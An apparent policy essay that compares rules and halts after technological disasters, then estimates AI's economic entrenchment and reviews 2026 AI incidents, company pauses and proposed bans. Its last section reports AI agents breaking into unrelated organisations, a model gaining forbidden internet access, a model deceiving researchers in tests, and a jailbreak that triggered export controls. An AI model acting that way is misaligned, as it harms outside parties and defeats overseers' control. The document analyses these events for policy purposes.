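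This explains the timing of safety rules well. After the Hartley disaster, the inquest jury recommended second shafts, the coal owners did not resist, and Parliament acted within seven months. After Upper Big Branch, a bill failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed. The ROTOR Act, which followed the 2025 collision over Washington, fell one vote short of the same threshold. For American cars, the deaths and the engineering remedies had both existed for a decade before General Motors had Ralph Nader followed, which created the political support for safety rules.

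Kingdon's account can also explain halts, if the waiting proposal is itself a halt. Germany already had one in its 2002 nuclear phase-out law, and American regulators had banned CFCs from most spray cans before anyone discovered the ozone hole. In contrast, the Obama administration had no plan to give up deepwater drilling in April 2010 and had just proposed expanding it. Its moratorium lasted less than five months. But somebody has usually proposed banning any given dangerous technology, so a historian can nearly always find a waiting proposal after the event. Kingdon gives no way to measure beforehand how ready a proposal is or how favourable the politics are.

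### Birkland: who was organised before the disaster

Thomas Birkland turned Kingdon's idea into something researchers could count. *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In a 1998 paper on the same four hazards, he coded witnesses at congressional hearings by their affiliation and the tone of their testimony, according to Farr's notes for an MIT course.

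Birkland writes in his own summary of the book (*Thomas A. Birkland*, Scholars Strategy Network) that most disasters draw more attention to a problem when they do more damage and get more news coverage, but that what follows depends heavily on the politics of each field. Earthquake specialists formed a broad and cohesive coalition that pushed for preventive measures, according to Mowl, another student on the course, while discussion of hurricanes was mostly about relief. Oil spills and nuclear accidents differ from both because people can blame somebody for them, so the argument about causes matters more.

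Birkland was explaining attention and new legislation in one country, and did not compare rules with halts. But his work suggests looking at who had organised against a technology before a disaster. Johnstone and Stirling (2015) reached a related conclusion in *Comparing Nuclear Power Trajectories in Germany And the UK*, which compared the two countries on nine criteria made up of 30 measures. On the criteria internal to the nuclear industry and its competitors, Britain seemed more likely than Germany to give up nuclear power, but the opposite happened. Criteria outside the industry fitted the outcome better, especially Britain's military nuclear programme and the quality of democracy, on which political scientists rate Germany higher.

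Johnstone and Stirling warn that their result rests on a single comparison. The other countries fit it only partly. The United States, France and China have nuclear weapons and kept their reactors, while Italy has no nuclear weapons and closed its reactors. But Japan, which also has no nuclear weapons, has restarted 15 reactors.

### Eleven cases compared

The table scores eleven cases on four factors, using conditions before or soon after each disaster. Three of the factors are dependence on the technology (from Collingridge), the availability of substitutes (from Perrow) and organised opposition (from Birkland). The history of air safety suggests the fourth, which is whether investigators found a specific, repairable fault.

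- Dependence is high if the technology provided about a fifth or more of a national supply, or if a large region or most households relied on it. It is low if the share was below a twentieth.
- A substitute is ready if users could have switched within about a year at a bearable cost, and partial if it was expensive or still some years away.
- A fixable fault counts only if regulators in the country that responded could order its repair.
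- Opposition means groups that wanted to stop or shrink the technology itself. Miners who wanted safer mines do not count.

American cars are not in the table, because no single disaster preceded the 1966 Act.

| Case | Dependence | Substitute | Fixable fault | Earlier opposition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, US, 1838 | High | Poor | Partly | None | Rules |
| Coal mines, Britain, 1862 | High | Poor | Yes | None | Rules |
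| Airliners, US, 1935 | Low | Ready | Partly | None | Rules |
| Passenger airships, Germany, 1937 | Low | Ready | Partly | None | Service ended without a ban |
| Reactors, US, 1979 | Medium | Ready | Yes | Strong | Rules |
| Bulk storage of MIC, India and US, 1984 | Low | Ready | Yes | Weak | Rules |
| CFCs, worldwide, 1985 | High | Partial | No | Strong | Phase-out |
| Reactors, Italy, 1986 | Low | Ready | No | Strong | Phase-out |
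| Deepwater drilling, US, 2010 | High | Partial | Yes | Strong | Short moratorium, then rules |
| Reactors, Germany, 2011 | High | Ready | No | Strong | Phase-out |
| Reactors, Japan, 2011 | High | Partial | Yes | Weak | Reactors idle, then rules |

In these cases, dependence on a technology does not explain why some disasters led to safety rules and others to a halt. Two of the six technologies with high dependence were phased out. Two of the four with low dependence also came to an end, but one of them was the airship, which no government stopped. Excluding airships, one in three technologies was halted in each group.

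Dependence does seem to affect how quickly a halt takes effect. The Zeppelin company stopped carrying passengers within two days of the Hindenburg fire, and Italy's reactors produced almost nothing in the year after Chernobyl. Germany took twelve years to close all its reactors. Industrial countries ended CFC production nine years after the Montreal Protocol, and developing countries ended it 23 years after. Governments that gave up something important allowed people time to adapt, or let them keep the equipment they already had.

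A halt is less likely when a technology has no good substitute. Neither of the technologies with a poor substitute was halted in any way, and France, which could not have replaced three quarters of its electricity, also chose rules. But having a substitute doesn't cause a halt, because a government that can do without a technology may still have no reason to stop it. Railways could have carried every airline passenger in 1935, and farmers could have bought other insecticides in 1984.

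The two remaining columns best separate the phase-outs from the other cases. In all three phase-outs, the technology already faced strong opposition, and local regulators had no fault to repair. Italy did not use the Soviet reactor design that exploded at Chernobyl, and Germany does not face tsunamis like the one that hit Fukushima. With CFCs, the chlorine in the product itself did the damage. None of the other eight cases had both features.

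A plausible reason for this is that when investigators name a fault, as they did with the DC-10, officials can order a repair and then end any temporary stop. A repair also weakens the case of opponents, who then have to argue that the corrected technology is still too dangerous. Opponents of American nuclear power were strong in 1979, but regulators could point to faults in a valve, the instruments and operator training. Germany's regulators had no such defect to correct, so the argument there was about whether to have reactors at all.

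However, whether there is something to repair is partly a political choice. France's regulator found emergency equipment to add after Fukushima, even though France was as far from the accident as Germany was. Merkel's government could have presented the same kind of review as a reason to keep German reactors open. The opposition may have led it not to, in which case the fault column adds little to the explanation.

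The number of deaths does not explain why some disasters led to bans and others to safety rules either. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a deliberately macabre comparison between the 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired electricity in 2010 and the roughly 4,000 eventual deaths from Chernobyl. On those figures, replacing the coal plants with Chernobyl-type reactors would have killed fewer people even with three such disasters a year. With the World Health Organization's estimate of 9,000 deaths from Chernobyl, the comparison would hold for only one disaster a year, which is still far more than any country has had.

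Public fear explains part of this. Perrow described surveys in which experts and members of the public rated the danger of thirty activities. The experts relied mostly on average deaths, while the public gave more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and harm to future generations. Nuclear power does badly on all three, which may be why it accounts for so many of the halts. But people in France and Britain presumably feared radiation too, so fear alone cannot explain why Germany closed its reactors when France and Britain did not.

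### How far the comparison can be trusted

All eleven cases are well known, which makes them a biased sample. They largely leave out disasters that led to no change, which tend to drop out of histories of regulation, and little-used products that disappeared after a few accidents, which hardly anyone wrote about. Lawn darts left a record only because a federal agency banned them.

The missing products could change the result for dependence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 20 forgotten technologies with low dependence and that 15 of them ended after an accident. Adding them to the table would mean that 17 of 24 technologies with low dependence had ended, or 71 percent, compared with 33 percent of those with high dependence, and the claim that entrenched technologies get rules would look strong. The table is therefore evidence only about technologies important enough for their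 disasters to be remembered, and among those, dependence made little difference.

The factors also overlap too much for eleven cases to separate them. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover only seven, whether a partial substitute counts as a yes or a no. In particular, every case without a fixable fault also had strong opposition. China after Fukushima is a rough test of what happens without that opposition. It had no damaged reactor of its own to repair, depended little on nuclear power and had little organised opposition, and it resumed building reactors after a pause of a year and a half. This suggests opposition matters more than the lack of a fault, although one country isn't enough to establish this.

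Two cases with identical scores can also have different outcomes. American airliners in 1935 and German airships in 1937 match in all four columns, but the airliner industry got rules and the airship industry disappeared. The most likely reason is that airliners had several manufacturers and passenger airships had one, a factor that none of the four explanations includes.

Hindsight affects the substitute scores more than the dependence scores, because shares of electricity come from records that existed before the accident, while the substitute column depends on guesses about the future. Germany's score of "ready" partly reflects the knowledge that its electricity supply held up, which ministers could not be sure of in March 2011. Scoring Germany as "partial" would put it level with Japan on both dependence and substitutes, and make opposition and the lack of a fault look even more important.

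Estimates made at the time are also biased, because they often came from people with an interest in the answer. For example, industry supplied the figures for how much equipment relied on CFCs. Governments can overestimate too, as the American government did with job losses from the drilling moratorium. A technology can therefore look more entrenched before a halt than it turns out to be. Ministers' decisions may depend more on what they believe than on what later proves true, so overestimates could themselves help to produce rules rather than bans.

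Another objection is that some technologies were already declining, and the disaster only decided when they ended. This is convincing for airships but less so for CFCs, whose world production was rising again in 1985. Decline is also hard to separate from opposition. Italy's nuclear programme, for example, had stalled largely because towns refused to host plants.

A wider comparison helps with some of these problems. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects studies of how governments responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, including a chapter on focusing events by Birkland and Warnement. Comparing several countries' responses to one accident, such as Fukushima, holds the event constant while politics and dependence on the technology vary. Financial crises add an industry that no modern economy can do without. The sample still includes only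 crises that people noticed, so the selection bias remains.

Finance fits the claim about entrenchment well. After the crash of 2008, governments rescued their largest banks, and in the United States the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put the largest banks there under closer supervision, with regular tests of whether they could survive another crash. But finance fits the rival explanation equally well. Hardly anyone campaigned to abolish large banks before the crash, and afterwards regulators had a long list of faults to correct, starting with how little of their own money the banks had kept to cover losses.

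## How much of the economy depended on AI by the end of 2026

Governments rescued the largest banks in 2008 because firms could not pay wages or suppliers without them. AI had a great many users by late 2026, but few relied on it as heavily as firms relied on those banks, and much of the investment in AI depended on the success of models that did not yet exist. The measures of entrenchment set out at the start therefore differ widely for AI, depending on whether they count users, output or capital.

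### Firms, users and revenue

The most reliable count of business use comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the six latest results, the last of which covered the two weeks to 4 October. It found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with between 21 and 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50. Most American firms have fewer than 50 employees, so the share for all firms must be close to the lower range.

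The trend is harder to read because the Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and in September 2025 about 12 percent of large firms said yes. It then began asking about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 about 30 percent of large firms said yes. The new question probably caused much of that jump, but the later rise to 40.7 percent reflects growth, since the wording stayed the same. A firm can say yes because one employee asked a chatbot one question. The Bureau's examples of AI also included voice recognition and machine learning, which firms used long before chatbots. On 19 October the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The new term may make earlier and later figures hard to compare again.

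Other counts are higher, mainly because they cover different firms. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That figure appears to come from Ramp, a corporate card issuer whose customers are not a random sample of firms. In a Goldman Sachs survey, 86 percent of small businesses used AI, but the survey covered only graduates of the bank's training programme, according to ANI's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

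The main figures on individual use come from OpenAI, which reported that its chatbot ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Nobody outside the company can check these counts, and they include people who ask only one question a week.

Revenue is better documented, at least for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The company is legally liable for false statements in its filing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts revenue for all of 2025 at $4.59 billion.

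At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's annual sales would be about $68 billion, including sales to customers abroad. That is about 0.2 percent of the American economy, which produces roughly $32 trillion a year. If all AI developers together sold five times as much, their sales would still be only about 1 percent. Sales understate the value of AI because many people use it for free, but it was still much less entrenched than British coal had been.

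### Using AI without depending on it

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In early 2026, 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

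Only 15 percent of the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Of the businesses that used AI, 63 percent used it every day, but 73 percent used free tools or spent less than $100 a month, according to ANI's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). In another survey, reported in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 44 percent of small firms said AI had helped them financially and 27 percent had seen no effect so far.

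The strongest claim of dependence comes from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. In its survey, 78 percent of small firms using AI said that limiting access to it would slow their growth, and 75 percent said it would hurt their profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Slower growth is a much smaller loss than having to close, and the Chamber had a reason to ask the question, since the same report warns of the cost of state AI laws.

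A minority of firms depended on AI more, and their number was growing fast. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, compared with about 950 a year earlier. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had the year before. Software companies were probably the most dependent. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September, but Anthropic sells Claude as a coding tool, so it has strong reasons to use it heavily and to publicize that use.

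### Growth and share prices

AI affected the economy more through construction than through use. Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth* reports that annual capital spending on AI-related goods and services had risen by about 1.2 percent of GDP, or roughly $385 billion, since early 2020. The equivalent rise during the internet boom of the 1990s was about 1.5 percent of GDP.

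The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and business spending on equipment rose 21.8 percent, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). How much of this growth came from AI depends on how one treats imports. GDP counts only what a country produces, so a server made in Taiwan adds to American investment and is then subtracted as an import. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips took away. His calculation leaves out data centre construction, which employs Americans.

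Two other estimates differ from his. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) cited an August report that AI could be driving about a third of growth. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cited analysts who calculated that imports of AI equipment had cut third-quarter growth by 1.5 percentage points. But subtracting these imports mostly cancels out equipment already counted as investment in GDP, so the figure does not show that buying the equipment shrank the economy.

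AI also supported growth by raising share prices. Total wages had risen only 0.6 percent after inflation in a year, and the economist Dean Baker argues from this in The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* that richer households were spending their stock market gains. He also thinks the AI boom was taking construction workers and equipment away from other projects. If he is right, some of them would be put to other work when the boom ended.

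Those share prices then fell. By 20 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was more than 10 percent below its 6 October record, according to The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year*. The seven largest technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in six weeks, according to AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Investors worried about heavy spending, election victories for candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction, and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. Customers could still use the same AI models throughout, so AI companies can lose value without AI becoming less useful.

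### What happened when users lost a service

A few interruptions in access give more direct evidence than surveys of what people lose without AI. At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that the number of Italian users releasing finished software fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Few programmers release software on any given day, and the drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation.

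They replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users over the four working days before and after the block and no longer showed the large drop. Experienced programmers were slightly less productive on routine tasks such as fixing bugs, and less experienced ones were briefly more active than before. The block was also easy to get around, because rival tools such as GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard stayed available and Italians could disguise their location.

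A longer study found a clearer loss. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months. Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4 percent during the block, measured by the projects they started and the changes they made or proposed to code. Novices lost the most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found. The longer study is more convincing on the size of the loss, because the earlier one covered only four days, a short time to observe a change in programming work. But both studies describe the tools of 2023, which wrote much less of a programmer's code than those of 2026.

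In a more recent experiment, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States received $40 a week to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. Most used it mainly for work or other practical tasks. The experiment shows that some daily users will give up AI for a modest sum, but not how many, because it included only people who had already agreed to the price.

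A US government order provided another test in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from that model and the more restricted Mythos 5. Officials had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check who its users were, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), and it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It then passed some routine tasks, including coding, to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026).

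The order grounded Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5, and did little visible damage. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, even though the model was unavailable for the last two and a half weeks. Customers still had the older models. An investor newsletter, Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, reasonably objects that nobody could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. A model that had been in use for a year might have been much harder to withdraw.

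Large users can also switch suppliers. The Department of War said in June that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other companies' models since its dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, according to a Fortune (2026) article on Anthropic's share sale. The department wanted to show that it could manage without Anthropic, so its figure may be too high.

### The cost of three halts

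In each of these events, users could switch to another model. A government could stop far more than one model, or something that nobody uses yet. The estimates below are for the United States and rest on invented assumptions where no source gives a figure, so they are useful mainly for comparing the sizes of the losses.

The Italian result gives a low estimate of the cost of switching off all deployed AI. The United States has about 1.7 million software developers earning about $145,000 each, or $246 billion in all. Losing 6.4 percent of their work would cost about $16 billion a year, or 0.05 percent of GDP. If AI now adds 0.5 percent to the output of the whole economy, which is a generous assumption given what executives reported, losing it would cost $160 billion a year, or $40 billion a quarter.

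Firms that have reorganised around AI would lose more while they changed back. Suppose they produce 15 percent of national output, borrowing the Goldman Sachs figure for full integration, and lose a tenth of their output for three months. The economy produces about $8 trillion a quarter, so they would lose $8 trillion × 0.15 × 0.10, or $120 billion. The total loss for the first quarter would be $160 billion, or 2 percent of output. If those firms lost 30 percent instead of 10, the total would be $400 billion. Most of the estimated loss therefore comes from a minority of heavily dependent firms, about which there is little evidence.

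Anthropic's revenue was about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If 30 percent of this came from its newest model, and customers moved two thirds of that spending to its older models when only the newest was withdrawn, the company would lose $130 million a week. Over a 19-day suspension like that of Fable 5, it would lose about $350 million, or 2 percent of its revenue for the quarter. Some of the lost sales would go to rivals, and users would lose only the difference between the new model and the next best.

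If a moratorium stopped the training of more capable AI models, users would lose nothing on the first day, but investors would lose money. Suppose share values fell by $4 trillion, about as much as technology companies lost in the autumn. By a common rule of thumb, households spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so spending would fall by $120 billion. That estimate is on the high side, because foreigners own some of the shares. Suppose also that half of the $385 billion rise in AI investment disappeared, and that half of the missing equipment would have been imported. American producers would then lose about $95 billion in sales, bringing the first-year total to $215 billion, or 0.7 percent of GDP.

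Users would lose out later, when improvements failed to arrive. If half of the 1.4 percent gain that executives expect over three years depends on better models, losing that half would cost about $225 billion a year by the third year. Few people would notice the loss, just as few Germans could tell how much their closed reactors would have saved them.

| Halt | Who loses first | How soon | Rough loss in the first year |
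|---|---|---|---|
| All deployed AI | Firms and people using it | Within hours | $280 billion in output, plus investors' losses |
| Newest model only | Its developer | Within days, easing as users switch | $0.35 billion for 19 days |
| Training of more capable models | Shareholders, chipmakers and builders | Share prices within a day, construction within months | $215 billion in spending |

The two large totals measure different kinds of loss. Switching off AI would take away a tool that central banks could not replace. A training moratorium would mostly reduce demand, which lower interest rates could partly restore, and data centre builders left idle could build other things.

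### Investors' stake in new models

These estimates support part of the claim that dependence protects existing services more than frontier development. Many users would feel the loss of existing services at once, whereas a new model has no users yet to defend it. In June, officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

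However, new models have defenders, because AI companies have committed to spending that only future growth can repay. Anthropic's amended filing lists $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that about $450 billion of Anthropic's commitments were for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, or two thirds to 95 percent of the company's annual revenue rate in the third quarter. Spread evenly over ten years, the full $895.4 billion would be about $90 billion a year, more than that revenue rate.

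A moratorium would not bankrupt Anthropic quickly. The company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover the $22 billion annual gap between $90 billion and $68 billion for six years, before counting wages and other costs. It could also use the computers meant for training to serve more customers. Its shareholders would do worse, since they had briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, expecting much larger sales. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

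The risk of losing customers depends on whether the halt covers everyone. If the government stopped only Anthropic, customers would gradually leave for better models elsewhere. An industry-wide halt would remove that risk, although companies selling models of similar quality would probably compete on price, which would help users and hurt investors. A developer therefore has a much stronger reason to resist a halt that applies only to it, or one that foreign rivals could ignore.

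AI companies were still signing contracts for more computing in 2026. The short moratorium on deepwater drilling is a closer comparison than American nuclear power after 1979, because the drilling industry was also expanding. Nuclear power is a poor guide because utilities had already stopped wanting new reactors.

AI companies' debts give lenders, as well as shareholders, a stake in new models. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and it has promised up to $86 billion to smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips, so a cut in its spending would also affect those companies' lenders. AFP reports that the European Central Bank has warned that AI companies' debts are opaque and that the companies own parts of one another and depend on one another's orders. Ministers considering a moratorium would struggle to find out who stood to lose and how much, and would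 have to rely on the companies for many of the estimates.

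## What followed the AI incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software on their own) broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the work. Despite these break-ins, no government had ordered a general stop to the training of new AI models by early December. Developers paused some of their training for days or weeks, and the White House obtained voluntary promises from them. Members of Congress proposed measures ranging from audits to a permanent ban.

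### Incidents and company pauses

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. An OpenAI agent had also entered Australian government systems in June. The Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The incidents caused no known deaths.

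The developers stopped some of their work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended the training that prepares its latest models for release. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training. On 20 September a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have, and the company paused work on its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

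| Announced | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
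| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Cancelled; a successor came out on 17 November |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

All these stops affected models still in development or awaiting release, and none took away a model that customers were using. They resemble groundings because each stopped one company's work while it dealt with a problem. But the companies imposed them on themselves, so they count as voluntary measures on the scale of responses.

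Unlike an airline with a grounded aircraft, OpenAI could decide for itself when it was safe to resume. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, repaired the weaknesses they found and restarted training. In October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs to other weaknesses, which they had found in an earlier review.

GPT-6.1 Astra disregarded instructions in internal tests and tried to deceive researchers, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI could block a model's internet access, but it had no similar fix for a model's tendency to exceed its instructions. It instead released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils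 New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers kept the original GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so the cancellation only delayed their upgrade.

OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026), but it has not given a figure. Some employees think the pauses were too short. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites a report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees consider the companies' strongest unreleased models too dangerous to release, and that some want no new ones trained.

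### The White House accord and the laws already in force

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a general slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and President Trump's opposition. It quoted Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, as saying, "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures."

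On 29 September Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, and an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. It resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, but provides for outside checks from the start. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that even one company abandoning its promises would endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

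In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, the federal government had already shown that it could get a model withdrawn, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to pull Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that officials used export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes, and lifted the restrictions through informal negotiations. They cite two legal scholars who consider such regulation less transparent and less stable than a statute. The administration has rejected permanent controls of this kind. Its Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

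Several states had binding rules, but these mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, according to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. States are now turning to outside checks as well. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and Illinois has also passed a law on audits. Newsom's order is the clearest case of a government speeding up a binding rule after the summer's incidents, although Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) links it to the early contest for the 2028 presidential election.

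The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 3 percent would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, the equivalent of grounding an aircraft. But the EU passed the Act in 2024 and California passed SB 53 in 2025, so neither law was a response to the incidents of 2026.

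### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most drastic proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a moratorium, safety rules and a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

The House bill covers any AI system whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that officials would adjust every year. The EU uses the same number to identify the models that get its strictest duties. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the bill's threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

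The moratorium would come first. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or release one that was not already public, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The bill sets no deadline for the staffing or the rules. As with California's 1976 moratorium on reactors, the industry could not meet the conditions by itself. A president who disliked the new department could prolong the moratorium by leaving posts empty, though one who wanted AI development to continue would have a reason to fill them quickly.

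Once the rules were in place, developers would submit a plan before building an advanced system and obtain approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This resembles the approval process for a new airliner, except that it would start before the product is built.

The ban would permanently cover any AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify its own functions. If regulators read the deception clause literally, it could cover existing systems, since GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive researchers in tests.

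People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. Others could be barred from the AI industry for ten years, and the government could break up companies that violated the law.

Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI. Models already on the market could stay, much as the Montreal Protocol let people keep their refrigerators. But taken literally, the bill's ban on modifying and fine-tuning would stop a developer from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous fault. Grounded airliners, by contrast, can return to service because mechanics are allowed to repair them.

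Multiple employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised its sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The Senate bill is still with the Commerce Committee and the House bill with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

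### The midterm elections

The November elections improved the bill's prospects somewhat. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the House bill's original sponsors, urged her party to make pausing advanced AI a priority from its first day in power.

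Some ballots also included measures on data centres, and most people who voted on them opposed the projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. They objected mainly to electricity bills, noise and other local effects, so the results are weak evidence of how many people want to stop AI itself. The votes could still affect AI developers, who need new data centres to train larger models. Local refusals had similarly held back Italy's reactors.

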